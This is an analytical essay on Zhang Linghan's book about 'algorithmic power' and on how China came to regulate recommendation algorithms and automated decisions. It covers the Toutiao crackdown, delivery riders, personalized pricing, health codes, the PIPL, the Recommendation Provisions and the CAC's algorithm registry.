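# Zhang Linghan's "Governance of Power" and the regulation of algorithms in China

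## The book, its author and the Chinese debate it entered

*Governing Power: Regulation of Algorithms in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (权力之治：人工智能时代的算法规制) is a 2021 Chinese-language book by Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing. It is about software that ranks people, makes decisions about them or chooses what they see, which Zhang treats as a form of power that Chinese law ought to constrain. Chinese legal writers call this algorithmic power (算法权力), which roughly means the capacity to steer, rank or decide about people by automated means that they cannot in practice avoid or contest. The English title is the one in Zhang's faculty profile (China University of Political Science and Law, 2022). "Governance of Power" is closer to the Chinese, which a Chinese reader could also take to mean "rule by power". The book won the ninth Dong Biwu award, a prize for young legal scholars.

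Zhang has also argued her case in law journals. The arguments attributed to her below come from those articles and her public statements, not from the book.

### Zhang Linghan

Zhang took all three of her law degrees at Jilin University, spent time at Cornell as a visiting scholar, and became a professor at the Institute of Data Law of the China University of Political Science and Law. Her background is in civil and commercial law. One of her earlier books deals with liability for harm to "virtual property", such as game items and accounts that exist only inside an online service. According to the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, she also translated a volume on American and Asian feminist law and sits on the council of China's family law research society. She has worked mostly in private law, which makes the word "power" in her title more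 striking than it looks in English. Sun and Xiao (2024) point out in *How Digital Power Shapes the Rule of Law* that lawyers who say "power" normally mean the power of the state. Zhang is therefore already taking a position when she applies the word to a company's software.

Zhang also advises the government. According to the China University of Political Science and Law, she is an expert member of the science and technology committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, belongs to the cybersecurity legal advisory committee of the Ministry of Public Security, and has advised for years on laws about algorithms, platforms, data security and AI. Both ministries later signed the Recommendation Provisions, China's first binding rules on recommendation algorithms, so she has had a formal tie to two of the four signatories. The university does not date either appointment, though,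 and it lists no committee of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator that drafted those rules. This is weak evidence that she had no part in the drafting, because Chinese regulators do not always publicise who sits in their drafting groups, as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, notes in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024). Sheehan talked to advisers who had worked on the drafting.

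Abroad, Zhang is best known for her seat on the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI, where she and Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, were the two experts from China. TIME's *Zhang Linghan* (2024) describes her as outspoken about regulating military uses of AI and giving small countries a say in global standards. It also reports that she told a seminar in June 2024 that the UN should be the leading body in the field.

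By then her attention had moved from algorithms to AI legislation in general. In 2024 she led the group of academics who published the Scholars' Draft, a proposed AI Law with no legal force. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What kind of AI Law does China need?"), Zhang (2024) argued that such a law should aim to promote development, be human-centred in design, and set out general principles first, with detailed regulation to follow in steps. The book has a rather different starting point, which is constraining power.

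### Recommendation algorithms, platforms and the CAC

A recommendation algorithm selects what a person sees next in an app. The software logs what each user opens, how long they stay and what they skip. It uses these records to estimate how likely the user is to open each available item, and puts the likeliest at the top. It then logs what the user does next and updates its estimates. Two people who open the same news app at the same moment therefore get different front pages that no editor chose.

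The companies that run such software at scale are platforms, whose online services connect and rank users, sellers, workers or content. Toutiao ranks news stories. Meituan, a food-delivery company, matches restaurants, customers and riders. Online shops can use the same kind of data to charge a loyal customer more than a new one, a practice that Chinese consumers call 大数据杀熟, or fleecing the regulars with big data. CSIS, another Washington think tank, published a translated essay that lists this practice, along with discrimination and collusion by algorithm, among the problems China had already tried to address through its E-Commerce Law and Consumer Protection Law. So before 2021 Chinese law applied to some uses of algorithms but had no rules written specifically for them.

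Those rules came from the CAC, which dates from 2014. Its central job has always been to police online content, and over several reorganisations it added cybersecurity and data policy. It is both a Communist Party and a government body, which Chinese officials call "one organization with two nameplates". The CAC knows content control well, but Sheehan finds that it has limited in-house expertise in the technical and legal side of regulating AI and relies heavily on outside academics, think tanks and companies. A single regulation may involve more than a hundred experts. A law professor's ideas could reach a rule through this consultation, and Zhang was one of many people close to the process.

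### The campaign against Toutiao

Official interest in recommendation algorithms began with Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines"), a news app launched in 2012 by ByteDance, which later created TikTok. By 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. In December of that year ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao was a neutral platform whose algorithm matched users with what interested them, "vulgar" or not. He said he did not want to instil values in anyone, and he rejected the idea that Toutiao needed an editor-in-chief.

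The timing was bad, because earlier in 2016 Xi Jinping had told the official media that their surname must be "the party". On December 23 the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, ran an editorial that answered Toutiao's founder point by point without naming the company, insisting that an age of algorithms needs editors-in-chief even more. From September 18 to 20, 2017, the paper's website published three more articles, one a day. The first said that algorithms had replaced human editors and were spreading vulgar content. The second warned that personalised feeds shut readers inside an "information cocoon", where they never meet other views. The third accused Toutiao of copyright infringement and called on the government to improve its regulations.

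The authorities then punished ByteDance in stages. In December 2017 the Beijing branch of the CAC summoned Toutiao's managers and reprimanded them for vulgar content and for running a news platform without a permit. Two days later Toutiao replaced its default feed of social news with a "New Era" channel, named after one of Xi's slogans. In January 2018 ByteDance held an event on making algorithms "open and transparent", at which a senior engineer explained the basics of how Toutiao worked. But in March state television exposed dubious medical advertisements on Toutiao, and in April the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of the app for three weeks. The broadcasting regulator also permanently banned ByteDance's joke-sharing app. Zhang Yiming apologised in public and promised to bring the algorithms into line with national values.

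Some of the complaints about Toutiao were fair. Medical advertising was a real concern, since a student had died in 2016 after a bogus treatment that he found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. An employee of another algorithm-driven app told Sheehan that whenever monthly user numbers fell, the team put more sexual content into people's feeds and the numbers recovered. But Sheehan thinks the main issue was control. Since 1949 the party had largely decided which stories the media featured, and even after private websites appeared, it could always find a person to hold responsible for running a story. Toutiao instead let software choose stories based on each reader's interests.

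Sheehan's evidence for this is partly indirect. He uses the number and tone of state-media articles to gauge what the party cared about. This is reasonable because the party uses its newspapers to signal policy, but the articles are better evidence of its public arguments than of its private reasons. The later rules support his account, since their content requirements closely follow the 2017 complaints.

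The episode is relevant to Zhang's book because it shows that officials worried about algorithmic power before Chinese lawyers gave it that name, and that they worried mainly on the party's behalf. They thought a company had taken over a decision that belonged to the party. A customer who is charged a higher price, or a worker whose pay is set by a program, has a different grievance, which is that they have no way to contest decisions made about them. Of the three articles of September 2017, the one on information cocoons comes closest to expressing users' concerns.

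### From crackdown to instruction

After the crackdown, the CAC began learning how the technology worked. In early 2019 it had an industry alliance set up a technical committee of platform companies, universities and think tanks. The committee drafted a pledge in which companies promised to protect user data and respect users' right to choose, and wrote technical requirements for recommendation systems in news and finance. By 2020 companies could apply for a certificate based on the news requirements. In December 2019 the CAC also issued broad rules on online content, which told platforms to use their algorithms to promote "positive" information and to adjust trending lists by hand. The rules mentioned a user's right to make selections but did not explain it.

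The political instruction came a year later, in December 2020, when the party's Central Committee issued an outline for building a "rule of law-based society" by 2025. Its section on internet law listed recommendation algorithms and deepfakes (realistic fake images or sound made with AI) among the matters that needed rules. The mention was brief and part of a very long list, but Sheehan reads it as a victory for the CAC, which had spent three years taking charge of the subject. A few months earlier, a magazine exposé about food-delivery riders had turned public anger on the algorithms that set their routes and deadlines, and had brought workers' interests into a debate that until then was mostly about news.

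### Lawyers take up "algorithmic power"

Sun and Xiao trace Chinese academic writing on technology and power back to work on digital television in the late 1990s, and find the phrase "digital power" in media studies by 2010. According to them, "algorithmic power" entered legal scholarship in 2018, and Zheng Ge and Zhang Linghan were among the scholars who argued in 2018 and 2019 that intelligent algorithms require new protections for people's rights. Since then, Chinese journals have published more than 50 articles on the subject. Most deal with algorithmic black boxes (systems whose workings outsiders cannot inspect), discrimination, privacy, or fair procedure.

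Proposals to regulate algorithms slightly predate the vocabulary of power. In 2016, during the scandal over the student's death, the legal academic Liu Deliang called for a state registry of algorithms that would include Baidu's search engine, arguing that nobody outside the company could tell whether it had tampered with the results for money. Liu's argument was based on concealment and did not depend on a theory of power. The new term described the relationship between a platform and the people on it as one of power. If that description is right, legal protections developed against the state, such as the right to a hearing or to reasons for a decision, might also be used against a company. The legal theorist Chen Jinghui drew this conclusion in 2020, arguing that the law should impose the basic requirements of due process on algorithms and that forcing open the black box was not the best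 way to intervene.

Fifty-odd articles in six or seven years is a small literature, and one productive author could stand out in it. It was part of a much larger body of Chinese research on digital law, which Song and Zhao (2024) survey in *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓（2018-2023）*. They describe a first stage concerned with computerised courts and a second that developed around the drafting of the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), when platforms, algorithms and privacy became central topics. Zhang's book fits the second stage. Song and Zhao also report a complaint from within the profession that much of this work neglects basic legal theory and produces "academic bubbles". "Algorithmic power" is an obvious target for that complaint, since it applies "power", a word with a settled legal meaning, to something new.

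Zhang's 2021 book on algorithmic power now reads as an early contribution to a debate in which scholars have begun to use the broader term "digital power". Sun and Xiao want lawyers to study digital power, with algorithms as only one part of it, because data and computing capacity also give control over people. Zhou and Huang (2026), in *数字权力的“第三领域”属性*, already treat digital power as a basic concept of the field and discuss whether it is public, private or a third kind of power.

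### The book among the rules of 2021

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | The *People's Daily* answers Toutiao's founder |
| September 2017 | Its website attacks recommendation algorithms in three articles |
| April 2018 | The CAC has app stores block Toutiao for three weeks |
| 2018 | Chinese legal scholars begin to write about algorithmic power |
| December 2020 | The Central Committee calls for rules on recommendation algorithms |
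| 2021 | Zhang publishes *Governing Power* |
| August 20, 2021 | China's legislature passes the PIPL |
| August 27, 2021 | The CAC publishes a draft of the Recommendation Provisions |
| December 31, 2021 | The CAC and three other agencies sign the final text |
| March 1, 2022 | The Recommendation Provisions take effect |

The official documents in this table differ in legal rank. A law (法律), such as the PIPL, comes from the National People's Congress, China's legislature, or from its Standing Committee. A departmental rule (部门规章) comes from a ministry or a body of similar standing. It ranks below laws and the regulations of the State Council (the central government), and must be based on them. Without such a basis, a ministry may not use a rule to reduce citizens' rights or add to their duties. The Recommendation Provisions are a departmental rule, which the CAC issued jointly with the market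 regulator and the two ministries that Zhang advises. Such rules can be written and replaced quickly, and Sheehan describes regulators who issue one, see how it works, and then issue another. The Central Committee's 2020 outline is a party document that sets out what state bodies are to legislate on, but it creates no rights or duties for users or companies.

The book cannot have started the process of regulating recommendation algorithms. The party had already called for rules on them before 2021, and the CAC had been preparing for them since 2019. If Zhang had any early influence, it must have come through the articles she was publishing by 2019 or through her advisory work. The book could at most have affected the wording of the rules.

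## What algorithmic power means and whether it is power

Zhang's idea of algorithmic power covers both companies and the state. Her 2019 article 算法权力的兴起、异化及法律规制 ("The rise, alienation and legal regulation of algorithmic power") described the algorithmic power of the public and private sectors as interwoven, a description Hao Zhibin (2023) quotes in *The Risk Scenarios of Algorithmic Administration and Its Legal Regulation*. The book explains why such power is hard to check. According to page 40, as cited by Zhou and Huang, a few actors monopolise the data and technical knowledge, so ordinary people cannot understand how the power works and a technical barrier shuts them out.

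Other Chinese definitions are narrower or vaguer. Chen Canqi (2023), in *平台滥用算法权力的法律规制* ("Legal regulation of platforms' abuse of algorithmic power"), describes a new social power that platforms derive from their technology, data and capital. This definition leaves out the state. Bao, Ma and colleagues (2024), management scholars who cite Zhang, define the power by its effects, as control and influence over people's behaviour through supervising them, setting norms and guiding what they think. By this definition, a fitness app has power over anyone who wears its wristband. The definition omits the condition that people cannot in practice avoid or contest the software. Most of the difficulties below come from that condition.

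### The argument in five steps

The case for legal limits below is a rough reconstruction from the work of Zhang and the scholars around her, so a weak step is not necessarily a flaw in her own argument.

1. Algorithms hand out things people need, such as work, pay and attention, and people change their conduct to get them.
2. Algorithms also help officials decide, and sometimes decide in their place.
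3. The people affected cannot see how the algorithm works, and in practice they cannot refuse it.
4. Whoever can direct people on those terms has power over them, with or without authority from the state.
5. The law should therefore limit this power, as it limits other kinds.

Zhang's remark about technical barriers and some survey evidence support the first half of step 3. Hao cites an analysis of 6,941 questionnaires in which about 56 percent of users had little or no idea that companies were applying algorithms, and about 65 percent knew little or nothing about the purpose. Companies could partly reduce this ignorance by telling people, and it doesn't show that users are unable to refuse, since a driver who understands nothing about a navigation app can still delete it.

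Some of the replies to objections below come from other scholars, who are named. The rest are the best answers a defender of the argument could give, and none comes from Zhang.

### Delivery riders

Food-delivery riders are the strongest case. According to Sheehan, the 2020 exposé in the magazine *Renwu* drew on work by Chinese labour sociologists and described how the algorithms exploited and endangered riders.

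Tian Silu (2022), a labour lawyer, explains the mechanism in *技术从属性下雇主的算法权力与法律规制* ("Employers' algorithmic power under technical subordination"). The platform tracks workers by location and other sensors, sends them instructions, scores and ranks their performance, and uses the ranking to decide who gets the next orders. Workers who follow the rules get better orders, higher commission and fewer penalties, while those who don't get lower scores and less work, so no manager has to tell them to hurry. Tian adds that the arrangement is exclusive and cannot be carried elsewhere, which ties workers more closely to the platform. Presumably a rider with a good record who moves to a competitor has to build it up again.

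Zhou and Huang point out that the same software also shapes customers' expectations by setting a delivery time to the minute. When the food is late, customers are likely to blame the rider.

So the software directs riders' conduct and they cannot see how. Whether they can refuse is less clear, because a rider can log off. Courts and agencies abroad have disagreed about similar work. In the Uber case of 2021, the UK Supreme Court accepted that drivers chose when and where to work, but found that once they had logged in, the company restricted their freedom to turn down trips, monitored their acceptance rates and controlled them through passengers' ratings. Two years earlier, lawyers at the US National Labor Relations Board had concluded that Uber did not control its drivers and merely connected them with customers. Tian, who reports both, proposes asking how far the technology has removed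 the worker's autonomy, for example whether the worker must carry out the program's instructions and whether the system alone sets the conditions and methods of work. This treats the ability to refuse as a matter of degree, which seems right, because a rider who needs tonight's income has little real freedom to log off.

The obvious objection to step 1 is that none of this power belongs to the algorithm. Tian himself calls it the *employer's* algorithmic power and regards the algorithm as technically neutral. He argues that riders appear to be trapped by software but are really subject to the capital and the employer behind it. He sees this as part of a long history. In 1979 the labour economist Richard Edwards wrote that factory workers came to resent the speed of the line instead of the boss who set it. Sun and Xiao also argue that algorithms are tools that become a form of power only when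 people use them on other people for some purpose.

A defender of Zhang should concede this. "Algorithmic power" can mean power that somebody exercises through algorithms. The means still matter because, on Tian's own account, software gives instructions more cheaply and quickly than supervisors can, reaches every worker at once, and adjusts itself as conditions change. It also hides the company's role as employer, which helps the company deny that it is one.

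But if the power is an employer's, labour law already has a theory of it. Tian sets out three traditional grounds for an employer's right to give orders: the need for order in the enterprise, ownership of the tools, and the worker's agreement in the contract. He favours giving more weight to the contract, because it limits what an employer may demand. But a platform's algorithmic power differs from its contractual authority, because after the rider has agreed to the contract, the software can change deadlines and priorities every day in ways the rider never discussed and cannot inspect.

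Chinese courts have also struggled to decide who counts as an employee. Tian describes two Beijing disputes that involved the same courier company and nearly the same facts. The court found an employment relationship in the case where the harm was grave but not in the one where the injury was ordinary. He disagrees with letting the severity of the harm decide the question. The concept of algorithmic power is useful for such riders because it identifies the control over them before anyone has settled their legal status.

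### A shopper and her personal price

Personalized pricing is a weaker case. In 2018 Chinese media reported that frequent users of ride-hailing and travel platforms were paying more than other customers for the same service. *Legal Regulation of Big Data Price Discrimination Algorithm* attributes the practice to the digital divide, opaque algorithms and the "alienation" of algorithmic power.

Competition lawyers say a seller has market power when it can raise its prices without losing its customers to rivals. Market power concerns a company's position among its competitors, whereas algorithmic power can also concern differences among its own customers, since a pricing algorithm can treat two of them differently on the same afternoon. Yet the two kinds of power overlap more than Chinese scholars tend to admit. Whether a shopper can avoid an algorithm depends largely on how much competition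 there is. If she can check the same hotel on another app, the first app has little power over her, however clever its software.

Concealment remains a problem even where there is competition, because a shopper who does not know that others are paying less has no reason to look elsewhere. The Beijing Consumers Association concluded in 2019 that this kind of discrimination was well hidden and hard for consumers to prove. So the shopper meets the first half of step 3 fully and the second half only sometimes. Chen lists both algorithmic discrimination and malicious blocking by platforms as abuses, but a shopper who overpays for a hotel room is harmed less than a business that may lose its livelihood because a dominant platform shuts it out.

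This unevenness lends support to the complaint that the concept is too loose to guide law. Hao reports that some Chinese scholars say an algorithm is power, some equate algorithmic power with the power of platforms, and others deny that algorithms are power at all. He asks whether, if the algorithm is itself power, the law should regulate the algorithm, the power, or something called "algorithmic power". He argues that algorithmic power is a compound of governmental, market and technical power, and that lawyers should study the relations between government and platform, platform and individual, and government and individual together.

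That describes the cases better than a single label does, but it does not settle when influence becomes power. The best reply is to apply the two conditions separately, as matters of degree, and ask how hard it is for the person to leave and whether they can complain effectively to anyone. The rider scores badly on both and the shopper on one. A concept that sorts cases in this way is not empty, but a legislator still could not write "cannot in practice avoid" into a statute and expect companies to know whether it applied to them. Some authority would have to set thresholds, by size or by type of decision.

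### Decisions by officials and their software

A government clearly has power, so an automatic fine or quarantine order raises a different question, which is whether the software adds anything to the power of the state. Hao gives two examples of such software going wrong. In one place, the authorities cancelled more than a thousand traffic violations because a flaw in the camera system had attributed offences by cars with one plate prefix to cars with another. The other example involves the health code, a coloured code on people's phones that determined where they could go during the Covid-19 pandemic. A mobile operator's location error turned one person's code red. The code stayed red even after the error was corrected, and the person ended up in quarantine.

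The software weakened a procedural protection here, though it did not create a new power to confine people. Chinese law on administrative penalties entitles people to be told the case against them and to answer it, but, as Hao argues, a system that decides instantly leaves no time for an answer. A procedure designed to restrain an official may have no effect when no official has considered the case.

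A second health-code episode involved an abuse of state power by new means, unlike the location error in the mobile operator's case, which was a software failure. In 2022, depositors at several village banks in Henan were given red codes. Liang Xin and Liu Tianying (2024) analysed 9,328 Weibo posts about the episode in *自动化行政裁量中算法风险感知的特征与演化研究* ("How the public perceives algorithmic risk in automated administrative discretion") and found a sudden and mostly hostile public reaction. They recommend clearer boundaries on discretion and a remedy for moral hazard, meaning the temptation of those who run a system for others to misuse it. Ordinary limits on officials already prohibit putting codes to improper use, so the algorithm explains much less about what went wrong in Henan than in the mobile operator's case.

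The mobile operator's part in the quarantine case also gives some support to Zhang's description of power as interwoven. Wang Xixin (2025), a law professor at Peking University, describes a "power spillover effect" in *数字行政与行政职权配置的变革逻辑* ("Digital administration and the allocation of administrative powers"). When government relies on digital infrastructure that it builds or runs with companies, some public decision-making passes to private operators, and nobody is clearly answerable for it. A theory restricted to either platforms or ministries would not cover this effect.

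Step 2 still overstates the role of algorithms. Hao says that in China they mostly form part of an administrative procedure while a person makes the substantive decision. "Assist" is therefore a safer description of current practice than "replace", at least as of 2023. The University of Cologne's *Rule by algorithm when code displaces law* (2026) goes much further and asks whether algorithms are displacing law as the main instrument through which the Chinese state governs, with the health code as one of two case studies. If they are, step 5 is doubtful, because it relies on law to restrain algorithms. Hao disagrees with theories of this type, arguing that algorithms remain an auxiliary mechanism of state power and that the government remains legally responsible.

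### What "alienation" adds

The second noun in Zhang's 2019 title, alienation (异化), is a Marxist term. In Marx, it means that what people make comes to dominate them as an alien force. Tian applies it to machines that relieve workers of heavy labour and then reduce them to appendages, and he blames the way employers use technology, not the technology itself. Chinese writing on algorithms uses the word more loosely, usually to mean that a power meant to be useful has come to work against the people subject to it and escaped the usual checks.

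In commercial use, this describes the riders fairly well. Dispatch software can match supply to demand quickly, and Tian accepts that it can even remove a supervisor's personal bias. *Alienation and Correction of Algorithmic Management from the Perspective of Behavioral Law* describes how companies then use it to extract benefits from workers and evade an employer's responsibilities, while basic labour protections break down and rewards and punishments become instruments of exploitation. In government use, the plainest example is the Henan codes, a system for controlling infection that served another purpose.

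But the two uses differ. A public health system has a public purpose, and one can say when officials have departed from it. A delivery company builds its software to make money, so software that squeezes riders to make more is still serving its owner's purpose. To call the result alienation, one needs a standard from outside the company, such as a minimum wage, safe working hours or fair dealing with consumers. Marx could draw his standard from his theory, since he thought the fault lay in who owned the machines, but a lawyer who borrows his word without that theory has to find one elsewhere.

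### Rival accounts

Hu Ling, a legal scholar who writes on internet platforms, does keep the theory of ownership. His 2024 book *Digital Architecture and Law* analyses platforms as a mode of production with four elements: accounts, data pools, algorithms and scoring systems. Sharma explains in a review of the same title that, for Hu, platforms profit mainly by steering users, which is also a form of social control. In *Recommendation Algorithm as Rule* (2023), Hu had already described algorithms as part of the digital economy's mode of production, serving mainly to move goods, labour and other resources around a market.

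This challenges the basis of step 1. A dispatch algorithm is useless without the rider's account, the record of scores and the pool of orders, and the platform owns all of them. Publishing the algorithm would not change that ownership. The best reply is that ownership explains who holds the power and why it is profitable, but not how severely it affects people. Two companies with identical infrastructure can set different deadlines, such as thirty minutes and forty-five, and that difference is most of what matters to the rider.

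Zhang's phrase about interwoven power also points to a problem with Hu's remedy. Hu wants the state to supply a single digital identity so that users can move between platforms. Sharma objects that this would work as promised only if the state had no interests of its own, and Hu acknowledges that it does have them. Sharma also argues that Hu pays too little attention to how workers find ways around the platforms and perhaps keep them in check, a criticism that applies to step 3 as well.

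Sun and Xiao's best example for their wider subject, "digital power", is a surveillance camera. Engineers can make its software accurate, but they cannot decide which street corner the authorities should watch, and that decision may matter more. This is persuasive for surveillance, but the wider term adds little for riders, because the score and the deadline control them. It also makes the concept even looser. Sun and Xiao say that digital power is a concept of social science and not yet a legal one.

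Zhou and Huang want a new category for digital power. They place it in a "third domain" between public and private, with its own "intermediate power", because technical systems increasingly direct people without anyone giving a command. They imagine a housing compound whose face-recognition gate shuts out residents with unpaid fees. The residents are excluded and punished without any order or legal document. According to Zhou and Huang, the system itself exercises this power, rather than the government or the management company.

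That last claim is hard to accept, because somebody bought the gate, connected it to the list of debtors and left it switched on. Treating the system as the holder of power would give that person an excuse. In *The Main Perspective of the Shape of Algorithmic Power and National Capability*, Zhang Aijun and Sun Yuxun (2021) more sensibly sort algorithmic power by who has it. The state uses it to govern and tends to expand it, companies use it for profit, and the public is mostly subject to it.

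Still, Zhou and Huang give the best defence of step 4 against lawyers who reserve the word "power" for the state. They start from Max Weber's definition of power as the possibility of imposing one's will on the conduct of others, and point out that medieval guilds, heads of families and commercial monopolies all had power over people without being governments. Zhang's usage is therefore less eccentric on this point than it looks to a lawyer.

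The remaining objections concern step 5. *Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Zheng, 2025) argues that regulation should start from institutions rather than goals. Zheng, who teaches at Zhang's university, wants to bring algorithmic power inside a reliable institutional framework and leave room for algorithms to develop norms of their own, partly to prevent the power from expanding unnoticed and becoming alienated. This corrects Zhang's programme more than it refutes it, because an institution needs a goal to judge whether it is working, and a goal like protecting riders achieves little until some body has the authority to inspect the software.

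Ding's *On the Legal Regulation of Algorithms* poses a deeper challenge, though not one aimed at Zhang. It describes algorithms as mechanisms through which people and machines make decisions together, and argues that the law should regulate them because they are not value-neutral. Ding therefore reaches step 5 without needing step 4. One could go further and leave riders to labour law, shoppers to consumer law and quarantined citizens to administrative law, with no general theory of power. Zhang's term adds a reason to extend to companies the protections people have against the state. That reason is strong where leaving is hard, as it is for most riders, and rather weak where customers can easily switch apps.

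## The legal limits Zhang proposes and what Chinese law adopted

In journal articles between 2018 and 2021, Zhang wrote about several legal protections against algorithms: a right to explanation, due process in automated government decisions, platform accountability and algorithm assessment. Liability for harm belongs with these, since someone has to compensate the people harmed when the other protections fail. Chinese law now has a version of each, mostly in the PIPL and the Recommendation Provisions.

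### The right to explanation

A right to explanation entitles people to learn the reasons for an automated decision about them. Zhang wrote about this right in 2018, three years before the PIPL. Her book's point about technical barriers suggests that people need it because they cannot contest what a power does to them without understanding how it works.

The right is in article 24 of the PIPL, which has three parts. Companies must keep automated decisions transparent and their results fair, and may not set unreasonably different prices or terms for different people. If they use such decisions to advertise or push content, they must offer a version that ignores personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. When a decision has a major impact on someone's rights and interests, that person may demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by software alone.

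The Recommendation Provisions add detailed rules for recommendation services. Article 16 requires a company to tell users that it is using an algorithm and to publish the algorithm's basic principles, purpose and main mechanism. Article 17 lets users delete the labels that the software has attached to them and turn off algorithmic recommendations. It also repeats the duty to explain decisions with a major impact.

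Neither law defines "major impact" or describes an adequate explanation. Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen (2024), who work at a Shanghai district court, complain that article 24 is vague and that judges have no rules for applying it. Their complaint carries some weight because their own court would have to apply the article. They propose that a judge ask whether the impact was major, whether the explanation was lawful and reasonable, how much detail the setting calls for, and what liability follows under ordinary civil law.

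Lü Bingbin argues that companies' duty to explain should cover useful information about the algorithm and its use, but not technical details or complicated mathematics. A delivery rider, for example, might learn that three late deliveries lowered her score and that the lower score moved her down the queue for orders. She could check that explanation against her own records, which she couldn't do with source code.

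Wang Yuan (2022) criticises the right to refuse. European law generally bans fully automated decisions, with exceptions, whereas in China the individual has to object. Wang thinks human involvement should be the company's duty rather than the individual's right, partly because that makes it clearer who is responsible. Wang seems right, since people who do not know software made a decision will not think to refuse it.

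A more basic objection is that explanations do not work. *算法错误侵害的社会化救济进路探讨* (2023), an article on compensating the victims of algorithmic error, argues that the internal logic of algorithms is hard to explain and that using the right places too great a burden on individuals. In *算法透明层次论* ("Levels of algorithmic transparency"), An Jincheng (2023) partly answers this objection by arguing that transparency matters for people's freedom and dignity whether or not it improves results. That is a good reason to keep the right, but a rider may still get no orders after receiving an explanation.

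Zhang's later work puts less emphasis on explanation. In 2024 she and Chen Zengbao of the Hangzhou Internet Court published a study of the legal regulation of algorithms. They call for fairer, more transparent and more explainable norms as part of a larger programme of specialised, context-specific and system-wide governance. They also list the industry's development among the interests to balance.

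### Due process when government decides by algorithm

Due process is the steps an agency must take before it imposes a burden on someone, such as giving notice and reasons and hearing the person's answer. In a 2020 article on due process, Zhang examines how automated decisions conflict with these steps. Tang Anran (2025) cites the article for the claim that algorithms create an information gap between the agency and the citizen and shorten the administrative process. The gap adds to the problem of speed that Hao describes, because even people who get time to answer may not know what they must respond to.

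China's Administrative Punishment Law, revised in 2021, deals with part of this problem in Article 41, which covers cameras and other devices that collect evidence. An agency must have the equipment vetted, publish its location, review each record before relying on it, and make it easy for people to see the evidence and reply. But Li Qing (2023) points out that the article covers only the gathering of evidence, not systems that impose the penalty automatically, which traffic police also use.

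Li would set different conditions for different systems. An agency could introduce software after its own review if the software stayed within the agency's existing legal authority. It would need the consent of the person concerned to use software that replaces officials in granting benefits, and new, specific authority from the legislature to use software that replaces them in imposing burdens. Usefully, the scheme is strictest where mistakes do the most damage.

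Zhang Qingbo (2025), another administrative lawyer, wants systems to notify people of their procedural rights and pause at a fixed point so they can state their case. He also proposes human checks and an audit trail. In the case of the faulty traffic camera, such a pause would have let the first few drivers report the wrong plate prefix before the system issued a thousand more violations.

Liu Qichuan (2026) is sceptical of building rights into software, because the rights then depend on the technology they are supposed to restrain. He also criticises applying traditional procedure unchanged, because it fits automated systems badly, and repairing it stage by stage, because that fragments protection. He favours protection across the whole process.

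Tang's objection is harder to meet. A machine-learning system decides an individual case and at the same time applies a general rule to everyone, so it combines an administrative decision with something close to legislation. If the rule is bad, hearings will correct the error one person at a time while the system keeps repeating it. Tang therefore wants review of the rule itself, which Chinese courts can do only to a limited extent. In a suit over a particular decision, they may refuse to rely on an unlawful lower-level document, but they cannot annul it.

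### Platform accountability and the algorithm registry

Algorithmic accountability means that those who run an algorithm must assess it, report on it and answer for its effects. Zhang published on platform accountability and algorithm assessment in 2021. The argument for these duties is that individual rights are not enough when users cannot inspect the software, so someone with expertise and legal authority has to inspect it for them.

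Article 55 of the PIPL requires an impact assessment before a company uses personal data for automated decisions. The company must consider whether its purpose and methods are lawful and necessary, how they affect people, and whether its safeguards match the risk. It must keep the report for at least three years. Article 54 requires regular compliance audits. China Justice Observer's *How Does China Address Platform Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-Making?* (2021) describes the scheme as assessment in advance and liability for results afterwards. The Recommendation Provisions add internal reviews of algorithms and a security assessment for services that can influence public opinion, and companies carry out most of the checks under both laws themselves.

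The algorithm registry gives the regulator a view from outside. Filing works as follows:

1. A company decides whether its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", which roughly means that it can sway the public or bring people together for some action.
2. Within ten working days of launching such a service, the company submits its name, the type of service and algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish.
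3. The national or provincial CAC has thirty working days to check the documents. If they are complete, it issues a number and publishes an entry. If they are not, it gives its reasons for declining.
4. The company displays the number in its app with a link to the entry, and reports later changes within ten working days.

The CAC collects much more information about algorithms than it publishes. According to the Carnegie Endowment's (2022) study of the registry's user manual, companies must give the name and source of every data set used in training and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric data. They also upload their security self-assessments, which the public cannot see. A delivery rider can look up a general description of a dispatch algorithm, but it does not include how much a late delivery reduces her pay.

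Shen Weiwei, who teaches at Zhang's university, argues in *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The myth of algorithmic transparency") that disclosure in advance is usually neither feasible nor necessary, and that holding companies to account afterwards works better. The best reply is that holding them to account requires evidence. A dated filing shows which data the company used and which risks it had noticed, so investigators need not rely on what the company says after an accident. This argument supports the confidential part of the registry more than the public part, and it holds only if officials read the filings.

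### From filing to something like a licence

Legally, a company files with the regulator after its service has started, but needs a licence before starting one. For generative AI, this difference has largely disappeared. The Recommendation Provisions already counted algorithms that generate or synthesise content as recommendation algorithms. The 2022 rules on deep synthesis, the official term for AI-generated media, extended filing to companies that supply the technology to others, as Sheehan describes. In 2023, further rules required a security assessment and filing for public chatbots that could influence opinion. Regulators tested the chatbots before release, and Baidu and several competitors opened theirs to the general public only after clearing the process that August. A public chatbot now needs both an algorithm filing and a separate registration of the service.

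This is legally awkward, because a ministry cannot create a licence through a departmental rule. Liu Tianlong (2025) reports that the legal nature of filing is disputed, and argues that it should count as a record of facts. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025), a study of filing for generative AI, proposes that the agency receive documents and check procedure. On either view, the CAC should not be able to keep a chatbot off the market by withholding a filing number. But few companies are likely to sue their regulator over this.

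### Liability for harm

Under article 69 of the PIPL, a company that harms someone by mishandling personal data must compensate them unless it can prove that it was not at fault. Zhang's account of power gives a reason to put the burden of proof on the company, because it has records that the victim cannot get. *Algorithm Liability in Electronic Commerce Law and Its Improvement*, which covers the earlier E-Commerce Law, similarly holds that algorithm liability should offset the power gap between platforms and customers.

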